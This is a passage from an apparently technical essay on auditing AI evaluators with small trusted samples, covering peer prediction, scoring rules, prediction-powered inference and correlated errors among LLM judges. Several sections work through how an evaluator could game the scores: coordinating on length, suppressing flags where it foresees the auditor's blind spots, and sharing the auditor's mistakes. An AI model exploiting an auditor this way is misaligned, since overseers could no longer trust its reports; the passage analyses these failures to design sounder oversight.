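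Burrell and Schoenebeck tested strategic reporting using simulated students and real peer grades from four semesters. The schemes whose scores best matched the quality of the reports were also highly vulnerable to strategic graders. Adding a statistical model of the graders made some schemes both better at measuring quality and harder to exploit. A principal who chooses the scheme with the highest spot check equivalence may therefore choose one of the easiest to exploit.

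Even without a low-effort signal, an "honest" report can be hard to define. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) point out in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* that agents usually observe something more detailed than the yes or no they report. An evaluator that thinks a change is 30% likely to be faulty must choose a cut-off to decide whether to flag it. They find that schemes known to be truthful for yes-or-no observations generally support only certain cut-offs in equilibrium. If the principal wants a flag for every risk above 20%, the evaluators may have reason to use a different cut-off.

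### What people did

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiment mentioned at the start, in which online workers learned to coordinate on false reports. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, the group visited a house that gave out M&M's and gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet, then claimed to a clown that it was one kind or the other. The house was equally likely to be one with 20% M&M's or one with 70%, so a player's own sweet was a clue to what the others had received. The clown paid each player according to everyone's claims. The experiment used four payment rules, and honesty was an equilibrium under all of them.

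| Payment rule | Games that settled on uninformative claims | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| All claiming M&M's pays $1.50, all claiming gummy bears $1.20, honesty about $0.91 | about 46% on M&M's | 5% |
| Claiming the same sweet pays $1.50 for either kind, honesty about $0.98 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Unanimous claims are not an equilibrium | under 5% on a fixed split, about 11% on near-random claims | none |
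| Unanimous claims pay $0.15, honesty about $0.50 | under 2% | none |

The last two rows are more worrying for a designer. Making unanimous claims unstable or unprofitable stopped players from making them, but it didn't make the players honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players answered almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the rule rewarded. Another group played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two thirds of those players were honest in every round.

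Peer prediction has done better in other experiments. The 2020 paper by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown lists three in which people reported truthfully. In one, as *Trick or Treat* describes it, John and colleagues (2012) surveyed psychologists anonymously about questionable research practices. Those rewarded using a peer-prediction method called the Bayesian truth serum admitted to more of these practices than a control group did. This suggests they were more honest, though nobody knows the true rates.

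The different settings may explain much of the difference in results. Players in the sweet-claiming game kept the same partners, saw what the group had claimed in every earlier round, and could adjust. Someone who fills in a survey once has little chance to learn what others will say. Gao, Mao and colleagues mention the fixed groups as a limitation and suggest reshuffling the players each round.

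### Length, tone and AI evaluators

AI evaluators are closer to Gao and colleagues' careless agents than to those in the simulation. In the tests of AI judges described earlier, all four judges tended to raise their scores when a text gained filler or made its claims sound stronger. Errors like these shift every judge's scores in the same direction, so they produce agreement. Copies of one model are an even clearer case, because they usually react to length and tone in much the same way without communicating.

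The agreement doesn't have to be perfect. In the running example, when a peer has flagged a change, an honest evaluator also flags it 43% of the time. If evaluators rely on a superficial impression instead, they score higher than they would by reading the changes, as long as they flag the same number of changes and match a peer's flag more than 43% of the time.

A group of evaluators that starts out honest has some protection, because an evaluator that judges changes by length scores zero on average when its peers read carefully. But if the peers judge a share x of the changes by length and read the rest, reading scores 0.088(1 − x) and judging by length scores 0.282x. Judging by length scores higher once x exceeds 24%, even if reading takes no effort. Copies of one model could pass that threshold together, because any training step that makes one of them rely more on length has the same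 effect on the others.

Xu and colleagues' measure also suits human workers better than AI evaluators. It counts the money needed to sustain effort, which matters to a principal who pays people or buys evaluations from a company. In training, a reward is only a number, so reducing it has little benefit. The scarce resource is trusted audits, which Gao and colleagues count.

None of this proves that AI evaluators will coordinate on length. Qiu and colleagues used a peer-based reward to restore truthfulness in a deceptive model, as a later section discusses. Evaluators built by different developers may also share fewer habits than copies of the same model do. Still, a principal who relies on peer scores to save audits assumes that the evaluators' careless errors are independent, and the evidence on AI judges suggests they are not.

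### Paying only for what the cheap signal misses

If the principal knows which low-effort signals his evaluators share, he can stop rewarding them. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, start from an asymmetry between careful and careless agents. Most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa. Someone who knows the answer is Maine also knows that most people will say Florida, but those who say Florida don't know that the answer is Maine. Similarly, an evaluator that has read a code change can report its length, but one that has only checked the length can't determine whether the change is faulty.

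Their method therefore asks evaluators for their quick impressions as well as their considered judgement. It rewards the judgement only for how much it helps predict a peer's judgement beyond what the quick impressions already predict. In the running example, the principal could group changes of the same length and calculate the agreement-minus-chance score within each group. An evaluator that judges only by length then gives the same answer throughout each group and scores zero. If length is unrelated to faults, honest evaluators still score 0.088.

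Kong and Schoenebeck give an example in which evaluators can check an essay's length, writing style or quality, and 80% of good essays are well written. Evaluators' impressions of quality are much noisier than their impressions of style. As a result, someone who checks only length and style captures nearly 99% of the information that a thorough evaluator shares with a peer, so an ordinary mutual-information reward would pay almost nothing extra for judging quality.

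After accounting for length and style, though, the thorough evaluator has 0.0115 units of information about a peer's judgement of quality, and the superficial one has 0.0041. The solution is to weight the quality judgement very heavily. Kong and Schoenebeck calculate that the cheapest weights that make thorough work worthwhile for the two most efficient of ten evaluators are about 424 for quality, 0.56 for style and almost nothing for length. A thorough evaluation then earns 5, just covering its cost, while stopping at style earns 1.86 and costs 2.

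This avoids the first two theorems of Gao and colleagues only because the principal uses knowledge that isn't in the reports, namely which signals take little effort to obtain. Kong and Schoenebeck also have a version that learns the order of the signals from the reports, but their analysis of it assumes infinitely many tasks. In both versions, thorough work is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, because a judgement of quality earns nothing extra unless some peer has also judged quality.

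Their 2018 paper is theoretical, but according to Xu and colleagues, a later experiment found signs of such a hierarchy of knowledge among human participants. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) proposes using the method to reward reviewers of scientific papers, who can also pass off a quick impression as a review.

The method fails if evaluators share a low-effort signal that the principal hasn't thought of. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of careless agents who all report the third letter of the third word. The large weight on quality makes this worse. Suppose the essay evaluators all call an essay good if that letter is in the first half of the alphabet, which is true of half the essays, whatever their length and style. Their quality judgements then share 0.693 units of information, and each evaluator earns about 294 instead of 5.

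The principal couldn't detect this from the reports alone, because they look like the work of evaluators with excellent and unusually consistent judgement. He would have to compare some of them with an auditor's verdicts. In the running example, telling a careful evaluator from one whose flags are unrelated to faults takes about 100 audits, which the principal could have used to reward the evaluators directly.

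## Paying, selecting, training or correcting an AI evaluator

Every proof so far that an evaluator does best by reporting honestly assumes that it maximises its expected score. A company that sells evaluations and earns money for each audited report comes close to this. It can compare versions of its system, spend more computing power on each code change when that is profitable, and withdraw a version that loses money. But once training has fixed the weights of the model inside the system, the model turns a code change into a report in the same way whether the principal audits 3% of the reports or none, and whatever score it receives.

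The usefulness of the audit sample therefore depends on how the principal uses it. He can use the scores as a reward in training, use them to choose among trained evaluators, or describe the scoring in the prompt and hope that the model responds. He can also do without incentives and use the 300 verdicts to correct the evaluator's reports statistically.

### A reward in training

Training on a score changes an evaluator's weights so that high-scoring reports become more likely. In theory, if the reward is the corrected score, the evaluator maximizes its average reward by reporting its best estimate of the probability of a fault. But the theory doesn't guarantee that training will reach this optimum.

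Noise in the scores is one obstacle. It doesn't matter to a risk-neutral agent, but a training procedure has only the noisy scores to learn from. An evaluator that sorts changes into a 2% pile and an 18% pile gains 0.0064 per report over one that reports 0.1 every time without reading the changes. With the auditor of the running example and the corrected score, the difference between their scores on a single audited change has a standard deviation of about 0.085. The evaluator that always reports 0.1 would therefore score higher in roughly one in ten batches of 300 audits. Detecting the difference reliably, by the standard used earlier for comparing evaluators, takes about 1,400 audits, and larger stakes wouldn't lower that number.

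Training by reward also works only on behaviour that the model sometimes shows. If the model never follows a variable through three files to find a fault, no score can reinforce doing so, and it may learn only to report the base rate adjusted for a few easily detected signals. Since the score is a known formula, the principal can instead calculate how a slightly higher or lower report would have scored and adjust the model's weights directly, as in ordinary classifier training. The model then no longer has to find the right number by trial and error, though it may still fail to learn a better way of reading code.

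A model that trains repeatedly on the same 300 audit verdicts can memorise them, and its score on those changes will then rise without any improvement on the other 9,700. The principal needs to keep some audits out of training to detect this.

The minimum audit rate, p = c/G, is much less meaningful here because it assumes an evaluator that saves effort when it expects few checks. Effort reduces a model's reward during training only if the principal deducts for it. After training, the model keeps reading the way it learned to, even if the audits stop, unless it has also learned to recognise when somebody is checking. Later audits can still show that its reports are poor on a new kind of code, but they have no deterrent effect.

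Training on a score has worked at least once, when Qiu and colleagues restored most of a deceptive model's truthfulness.

### A basis for choosing

A principal can choose among finished evaluators even if none of them responds to being scored. The principal scores them on the same audited changes and keeps the one with the highest average score. The scoring rule should still be strictly proper, because otherwise an evaluator that overstated its confidence could outscore an equally good one that reported its actual confidence.

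The audit sample may be too small to select the best evaluator. Separating the two competent evaluators A and B from the earlier example takes about 2,000 audits. The winner's score is also too high on average, because luck helped it win. Suppose ten evaluators are all as good as A, each agreeing with the auditor on 80.6% of changes in the long run. If their luck is independent, the top scorer will agree with the auditor on about 84% of 300 audited changes. The principal needs fresh audits to find out how good the chosen evaluator is.

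He might try to avoid this work by ranking the candidates on another AI's verdicts, but that ranking can be badly wrong. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives a simple example. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions, and every candidate correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some that it gets wrong. The judge disagrees with a candidate on those extra questions and marks its correct answers as mistakes, so the resulting ranking is the exact reverse of the true one. More generally, if a judge's verdicts are correct 85% of the time for every candidate, its ranking is guaranteed to be right only for candidates whose true scores differ by more than 30 percentage points.

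AI verdicts can still help if the principal combines them with human ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses a judge's predictions to narrow each model's range of plausible ranks, and certifies a model as one of the top k only when its whole range falls within the top k. A perfect judge would make human feedback unnecessary, but the paper gives a theorem on why human sampling has to continue with real judges.

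### An incentive in the prompt

No theorem covers a frozen model that is promised a reward it will never receive. The model may act as if the reward mattered, because it learned from text by people who care about rewards, but this is a guess. Su's trials with two language models found no detectable effect of such promises.

A scoring rule in the prompt may still be useful as a definition, because it can clarify whether the principal wants the probability of a fault or of a flag. Audited examples in the prompt may also help by showing the model how its reports tend to err.

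### Correcting the average

Statistical correction works even if the evaluator is lazy, biased or indifferent to its score. The standard method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientists who have many cheap machine predictions and few trusted measurements. For an average, it resembles an older technique from survey sampling. The principal takes the evaluator's average over all items and adds the mean audited error:

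estimate = average of a over all changes + average of (z − a) over the audited changes.

Suppose for now that the auditor is perfect. The evaluator's reports average 0.14 over the 10,000 changes, which, taken at face value, implies 1,400 faulty changes. On the 300 audited changes, the reports average 0.15, but the auditor finds 33 faults, a rate of 0.11. The mean audited error is therefore 0.11 − 0.15 = −0.04, and the corrected estimate is 0.14 − 0.04 = 0.10, or 1,000 faulty changes.

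The audits alone would have given 0.11. The corrected figure is lower because, according to the evaluator's reports, the sample happened to contain slightly riskier changes than the whole batch. The corrected estimate is right on average because the evaluator's expected mean error is the same on a random sample as on the whole batch, so its bias cancels out.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95% confidence interval as the estimate plus or minus

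1.96 × √(variance of the audited errors/300 + variance of the reports/10,000).

The second term is tiny, so the width depends almost entirely on how much the evaluator's errors vary, and a constant error would do no harm.

Evaluator A flags 80% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the errors in such yes-or-no verdicts as the rate of wrong verdicts minus the squared bias. A is wrong on 11% of changes and flags 7 percentage points too many, so the variance is 0.11 − 0.07² = 0.105. The resulting interval is ±3.7 percentage points, compared with ±3.4 points from the 300 audits alone, so using the evaluator makes the estimate less precise.

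The remedy is to give the evaluator's contribution a weight between 0 and 1. For A the best weight is about 0.43, which shrinks the interval to ±2.8 points. With the best weight, an evaluator that carries any information about the truth can only reduce the variance. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) takes this principle from statistical theory.

How much it helps depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the evaluator's reports and the verdicts. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of audits that would be equally precise without the evaluator:

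effective audits = n/[1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)].

Here n is the number of audits and N is the number of items. The table applies this to a case where a perfect auditor checks 300 of the 10,000 changes.

| Evaluator | Wrong on | ρ² | 300 audits are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 10% | 0 | 300 |
| B: finds 60% of faults, flags 10% of sound changes | 13% | 0.18 | 360 |
| A: finds 80%, flags 10% | 11% | 0.31 | 430 |
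| Finds 80%, flags 2% | 3.8% | 0.62 | 750 |

The evaluator that passes everything is right more often than A but contributes nothing. In Arawjo's simulations, an AI judge brought clear gains once ρ² reached about 0.4 and wasn't worth using below 0.2. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition a study compares, and the accompanying software doesn't report corrected statistics for fewer than 15.

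### Random audits and good labels

Work from 2026 separates what makes a correction valid from what makes it precise. Suppose every change has its own probability π of an audit, and m is a prediction of the auditor's verdict, built from any number of AI judges. Let R be 1 if the principal audits the change and 0 if he doesn't. Each change then contributes

m + (R/π)(z − m).

An audited change that had a 10% chance of being audited counts ten times, because it also represents similar changes that weren't audited. Since R/π averages 1, the two m terms cancel on average and leave z, however bad the prediction is. A bad prediction only makes the contributions vary more.

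*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this fact. The method uses past audits to learn where human verdicts are hardest to predict, and audits more often there. Unlike ordinary intervals, its intervals stay valid even if the principal checks them after every audit and stops once they are narrow enough.

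Simulations tested the method with three AI judges and 10,000 items, about a fifth of which went to a human. In one test, all three judges were strongly biased in the same direction. In another, the correlation between the judges' errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82. In a third, the judges interpreted an important clue backwards on the same 8% of items. The intervals kept their stated 95% coverage in all three tests, and the method still needed fewer human labels than the rival methods.

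On real data, they estimated how often a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agrees with people's preferences between chatbot answers. Their method needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. Both methods already use AI judges, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the judges reduce the number of labels needed compared with using human labels alone.

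Besides random audits with known probabilities, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) requires that every item have some chance of an audit, that the prediction for an item never use that item's own label, and that the human labels be valid. A principal breaks the rule about predictions if he trains the evaluator on the 300 audited changes and then corrects it with the same 300. Its errors on those changes will look smaller than they are elsewhere. Arawjo warns that even adjusting a judge's prompt after glancing at the labelled items has this effect.

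The auditor in the running example does not meet the requirement of valid labels. It flags 17% of changes, so the corrected estimate centres on 17% even if the evaluator's own reports average the true 10%. The principal can use the auditor's known error rates to convert the result to 10%, but this widens the interval. The evaluator's reports also add less precision, because they correlate less with the auditor's noisy verdicts than with the truth. With this auditor, 300 audits combined with evaluator A's reports are only about as informative as 330 audits alone, and the interval for the share of faulty changes is ±5.8 points, twice as wide as with a perfect auditor. Conversion also requires conditional independence, meaning that the evaluator's and auditor's errors are unrelated once the true state of a change is given. If both overlook the same faults, the audit does not record those faults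 as evaluator errors.

Researchers often skip the correction when a judge agrees well with people on a small test set, but Arawjo's simulations show that this is unsafe. In one case with yes-or-no scores, agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). When there was no real difference, tests on the uncorrected scores still reported one about 37% of the time, compared with the intended 5%. A judge can agree with people on most items and still be biased toward one side of a comparison. In an example that Arawjo constructed, a new prompt makes an AI's feedback shorter and better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge's bias toward longer feedback cancels out almost all of the improvement.

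The methods so far estimate averages, so they can tell the principal that about 1,000 of the 10,000 changes are faulty, but not which ones to send back. In *AURA*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) address this problem for judges that choose the better of two answers. Their method starts from a few human-checked comparisons and learns to estimate, for each of the others, whether a person would agree with the judge. It uses the checked comparisons to infer how far to trust the judge on similar ones, and sends uncertain cases to people. They prove that the estimates converge, under assumptions about each step. Whether they converge to the right values depends on whether similar-looking comparisons really are alike, which correcting an average doesn't require.

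### Why correction rarely halves the work

Dorner and colleagues ask how far an AI judge can reduce the number of true labels needed to evaluate a model. In their setting, each of the model's answers is right or wrong, and the principal wants to know the share that are right. The judge gives a verdict on every answer, and a random sample of answers also receives true labels. They prove that no unbiased estimate from these data can be more precise than one based on 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many true labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model. In that case, even unlimited AI verdicts can at most halve the number of true labels the principal needs.

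To see where the one half comes from, suppose the model is wrong on 10% of items and the judge is also wrong on 10%. The judge is most useful if it catches all the model's errors, so that its own mistakes are all false alarms. It then flags 20% of the answers, and half of its flags are wrong. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, which makes each label worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. Any other mix of misses and false alarms with the same total gives a lower ρ². The factor approaches 2 only as both error rates approach zero.

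The limit applies to evaluator A if we treat the 10,000 changes as the work of one AI programmer. The programmer is right 90% of the time and A 89%, so 300 audits could be worth at most 600. The limit does not apply to the evaluator with few false alarms, which is right 96% of the time. For judges that make fewer mistakes than the model they judge, Dorner and colleagues prove a more general version for prediction-powered inference, in which a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model can multiply the value of the labels by at most 2/ε. A tenfold saving in labels is therefore possible only if the judge makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model.

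Measured savings in labels were smaller still. Dorner and colleagues had models from 2024 judge one another on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The savings factor stayed below two, often well below, except when strong judges assessed a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts comparing chatbot answers, the factor sometimes came close to two but never reached it. Letting the judge give probabilities helped a little, but savings for frontier models remained small. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports only small gains in precision when AI judges supplemented workers' ratings of answers to occupational tasks, and concludes that neither good ranking nor a corrected average shows that a judge saves labels.

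The limit depends on several conditions, and it may be avoidable where one of them fails. One condition is that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. For many tasks checking is easier, and a specialised evaluator can then be far more accurate than the model it checks.

It also assumes that every item has the same chance of a human label. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends collecting more human ratings where the AI's ratings predict them poorly. The reports of the evaluator that sorts the changes into two equal piles, with fault rates of 2% and 18%, make 300 random audits by a perfect auditor as informative as about 320 without the reports. If the principal instead audits 80 changes from the safer pile and 220 from the riskier one, and gives each pile half the weight in the average, the 300 audits are as informative as about 390. Dorner and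 colleagues tried a related method and found that it, too, rarely more than doubled the value of the labels at the frontier.

Outside knowledge can also replace labels. A principal who knew evaluator A's exact error rates could calculate the number of faulty changes from its flags without any audits, but a small mistake about those rates would cause a large error in the result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate. The theorem covers only unbiased estimates, so a principal who accepts a small bias can sometimes do better if the limits are right.

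A panel of judges would avoid the limit if voting made it accurate enough, which requires the judges' errors to be fairly independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between judges' errors in panels that each used a single Qwen3 model. With the smallest of these models, a panel of five was right 48.2% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 46.3% for a single judge.

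A panel of different models does better, but not by much. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models judge whether one sentence follows from another, using questions on which people often disagree. The panel's answers matched the spread of human opinion about as closely as two to four randomly chosen human answers per question would. By the paper's extrapolation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to at most four human answers per question.

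### Many predictors of one trusted judge

A small trusted sample can also define what a crowd of predictors should predict. *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (Christiano, 2016) proposes this for online discussions. A trusted moderator judges a few comments, and a machine-learning model learns to predict those judgements, using ordinary users' ratings as further evidence. The model then does most of the moderating. Much of its information comes from the users, so if their ratings were unrelated to what the moderator values, more checks by the moderator would reveal the problem but couldn't fix it.

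Checking the comments on which users disagree most makes sense if the moderator wants to settle disputes. For estimating an average, it did markedly worse than random auditing in simulations by Gao, Hu and colleagues, even with the right weights. And if the moderator never checks undisputed comments, they won't discover the ones that everybody misjudges in the same way.

Gooen (2018), in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, extends the idea to research papers, the value of projects, estimates of risk and important actions by AI systems. People, and later AIs, predict what an intensive evaluation would conclude, and only some items receive that evaluation. A later post, *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, discusses how to divide a budget between predictors and evaluators, and suggests that the organiser can probably spend little on evaluators.

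Gooen and several colleagues tried this on historical research in 2019. Forecasters predicted the probability that the researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand would assign to various claims from a book on the Industrial Revolution, and she then evaluated a random selection of the claims. Because the trial used one evaluator and one book, it tested whether such an arrangement is workable but could hardly show how much expert time it saves in general. Such a scheme also doesn't directly reward forecasters for explaining a finding well, since it scores only their predictions.

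Deep Funding uses a similar design to divide money among the many open-source projects that the cryptocurrency network Ethereum depends on. Anyone may submit a full set of weights, usually computed by an AI model, estimating how much each project contributed. A human jury compares a small sample of pairs of projects, and the submissions that best fit the jury's answers determine the payments.

The audit sample here is used both to choose among the submissions and to reward the people who made them. These entrants can revise their models in response, so the incentive theorems can apply to them. But a prize for the best fit also encourages entrants to gamble, as in any tournament, and a lot depends on the jury's comparisons. If the organisers blend 40 submissions and fit a separate weight to each, they need far more than 40 comparisons before a close fit is good evidence that the blend is accurate.

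## When the auditor is an AI or is weaker than the evaluator

A second AI could check the 300 code changes in minutes, or even check all 10,000. Human experts could do the audit instead, but the evaluator may understand the code better than they do. Mistakes alone don't disqualify either kind of auditor. Even with a d of 0.1, honesty is still the dominant strategy, as long as the principal knows the auditor's error rates and the errors are unrelated to what the evaluator saw. The scheme fails when the evaluator can predict the auditor's mistakes.

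### Accuracy, bias and impartiality

An auditor's verdict has to depend on whether the change is faulty. AI verdicts usually do, but sometimes only loosely. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), four small open-weight models rated answers to benchmark questions from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32, compared with 4.90 and 1.60 when the prompt included the right answer. A principal who had the right answer wouldn't need an auditor, but larger models would probably do better without it.

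The principal also has to know the auditor's bias. This is easier with an AI than with a person, because he can run the AI on thousands of changes with known answers and then keep using the same version. But the error rates he measures may hold only for the exact set-up he tested. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models compare pairs of answers, with every pair shown in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner 55.4% of the time. Choosing at random would have changed it only 50% of the time, so the verdicts must have depended systematically on position.

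Finally, the auditor must not gain from giving one verdict rather than another. A frozen model has nothing to gain, but it may still favour text that resembles its own. Awuni and colleagues tested for this by keeping the answers fixed and comparing the judges. Comparing one judge's support for its own family with its support for others would make a family look biased if its answers were simply better. Answers from Qwen models won 62.0% of their comparisons when a Qwen model judged, and 54.4% when models from the other families judged. The average advantage across the four families was 6.7 percentage points. Much of this advantage was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge, which suggests that familiarity plays a part.

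Other work finds less favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer its own wrong answer only because the question is too hard for it, so the fair comparison is with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from an equally capable model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, which removes differences in style. Judges showed no preference for their own selections when they didn't know who had made them. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. A principal can remove such labels more easily than a recognisable style.

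### Errors the evaluator can foresee

Suppose that 150 of the 10,000 changes have a confident style, with tidy names and a comment explaining every step. The evaluator has read them carefully and believes that each has a 60% chance of a fault. It has also learned that the auditor flags only 5% of changes in this style, whether or not they are faulty. The principal corrects the score using the auditor's average error rates, so the evaluator's best report is

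(0.05 − 0.1)/0.7 = −0.07.

A report can't be negative, so the evaluator reports 0. Its expected score is then 1.07, compared with 0.63 for an honest report of 0.6. The principal sees 150 changes that look as safe as any in the batch, although about 90 are faulty.

The average error rates can be exactly right while this happens, as with the auditor that missed faults behind tidy tests. Here the auditor passes about 86 of the 90 faulty changes in the confident style. If it also passes about 114 of the other 910, it passes 200 of the 1,000 faulty changes, so e1 is 0.2, as the principal assumed. A test with 50 known faults would include only four or five in this style, and its overall result would look normal. Liu and Chen assume that an agent's error rates are the same on every task, but this auditor's error rate depends on the style of the change.

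Asking for a forecast of the verdict doesn't help either, because the 150 changes would then rank below ordinary changes that the evaluator knew to be sound. If the principal found out about the style, he could use separate error rates for it, but they would be e1 = 0.95 and e0 = 0.05, which give d = 0. He would therefore need a different auditor for those changes.

Smaller blind spots do less damage. If the auditor caught half the faults in these changes and still flagged 10% of the sound ones, the evaluator would report about 0.34 instead of 0.6.

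All of this can happen without the evaluator reasoning about the auditor. If training uses the scores as a reward, low reports on confident-looking changes will score well and become more common. A batch of 300 audits includes only four or five of these changes, so the evaluator may take a long time to learn the pattern. Auditing more changes, for example by having a cheap AI auditor check all 10,000, would reduce random noise but also let the evaluator learn the auditor's habits much faster.

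### How often language models make the same mistakes

An evaluator can also score higher by sharing the auditor's mistakes. For example, a copy of the auditor would give the same verdict as the auditor on every change. If it is wrong on 11% of changes, its quadratic score against the truth would average 0.89, but its corrected score against the auditor averages 1.17. A perfect evaluator averages 1, so a principal who chose by score would prefer the copy to an evaluator that never errs. An average well above 1 would be a warning, because an evaluator whose errors are independent of the auditor's has an expected score of at most 1. However, sharing only some of the auditor's errors can inflate a score without raising it above 1.

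Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second set of 349 models, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

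Some of this agreement probably arises because certain wrong options are more tempting than others, which would affect people too. The reason doesn't matter for an audit, because the errors are related either way. Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, marking other models against its answers. The marks were too high for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, and too low for more accurate models. They recommend calibrating each model-judge pair against true answers.

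Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models agree often just by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were unrelated. If each model is right on 60% of questions with four options, chance agreement is 41%. If they actually agree on 70% of the questions, their similarity is 0.49. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

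Nine models then judged free-text answers by 39 models, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects the models' accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for it. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues note that proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

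The models in both 2025 papers are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning. The test covered 5,003 verdicts on essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. Although they reason before they answer, three language models from 2026 repeated the wrong verdict on 96.0% of the first decision model's most confident errors, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For the second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Larger models from the same three companies also repeated the errors.

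An "error" here is a departure from human ratings, which are themselves noisy. Most of the AI judges were also stricter than the human raters on most of the graded scales. Shared strictness can be corrected if it is constant, so the figures may overstate the problem. Still, having a decision model pass its least confident verdicts to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the cut-off was chosen in hindsight. A principal therefore can't assume that an auditor from another company, or one with a different design, will make errors that are independent of the evaluator's.

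### When the auditor reads the report first

Conditional independence also fails if the evaluator's report influences the verdict. Guerra and colleagues tested a similar influence by having six models rate the same answer twice, once alone and once alongside other people's supposed views on the question. One model gave higher ratings when these views were all correct and lower ratings when they were all wrong. Four models did the opposite, and one model's ratings hardly changed on the main benchmark, so averaging the six would have hidden most of these shifts.

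Suppose the auditor in the running example reads the evaluator's report before checking the change. A report of 1 raises the probability of a flag by 10 percentage points, a report of 0 lowers it by 10 points, and the effect varies linearly in between. Under the corrected quadratic score, an evaluator whose belief is 0.6 maximizes its expected score by reporting 0.73, and one whose belief is 0.7 does so by reporting 0.97. If the effect were reversed, the evaluator with a belief of 0.6 would report 0.56.

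The principal can prevent this by hiding the report from the auditor, but then the auditor also loses any evidence the evaluator has found, which a weaker auditor may need.

### Human auditors who know less than the evaluator

A human auditor has to meet the same conditions. If all her mistakes were random lapses of attention, the principal could measure her error rates and correct for them, however much better the evaluator was. But a weaker auditor's mistakes cluster on hard items, and a stronger evaluator can often tell which items those are.

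Suppose that some faults appear only when three files interact, and that human auditors flag these changes 10% of the time, as often as sound ones. An evaluator that is certain of such a fault does best to report

(0.1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.

In effect, the principal pays the evaluator to leave out the faults for which he most needs it.

Experts' answers can already be less reliable than those of the model they are used to mark. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a solution by a specialist in the field. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several of them wrong. The researchers then looked more closely, consulted the specialists, and found subtle errors in the original solutions. The model's answer was right in all of those cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

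In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined problems from six benchmarks and traced 308 errors to their source. The model made 19 of them, 194 came from the benchmark, for instance from a wrong solution or a missing assumption, and 95 came from the grading. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key listed √6P/18, which is the same number.

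We should expect this when a strong model is scored against a less accurate key. Suppose the model is right on 98% of yes-or-no questions, the key is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 11.6% of questions, and the key will be wrong in 84% of those disagreements.

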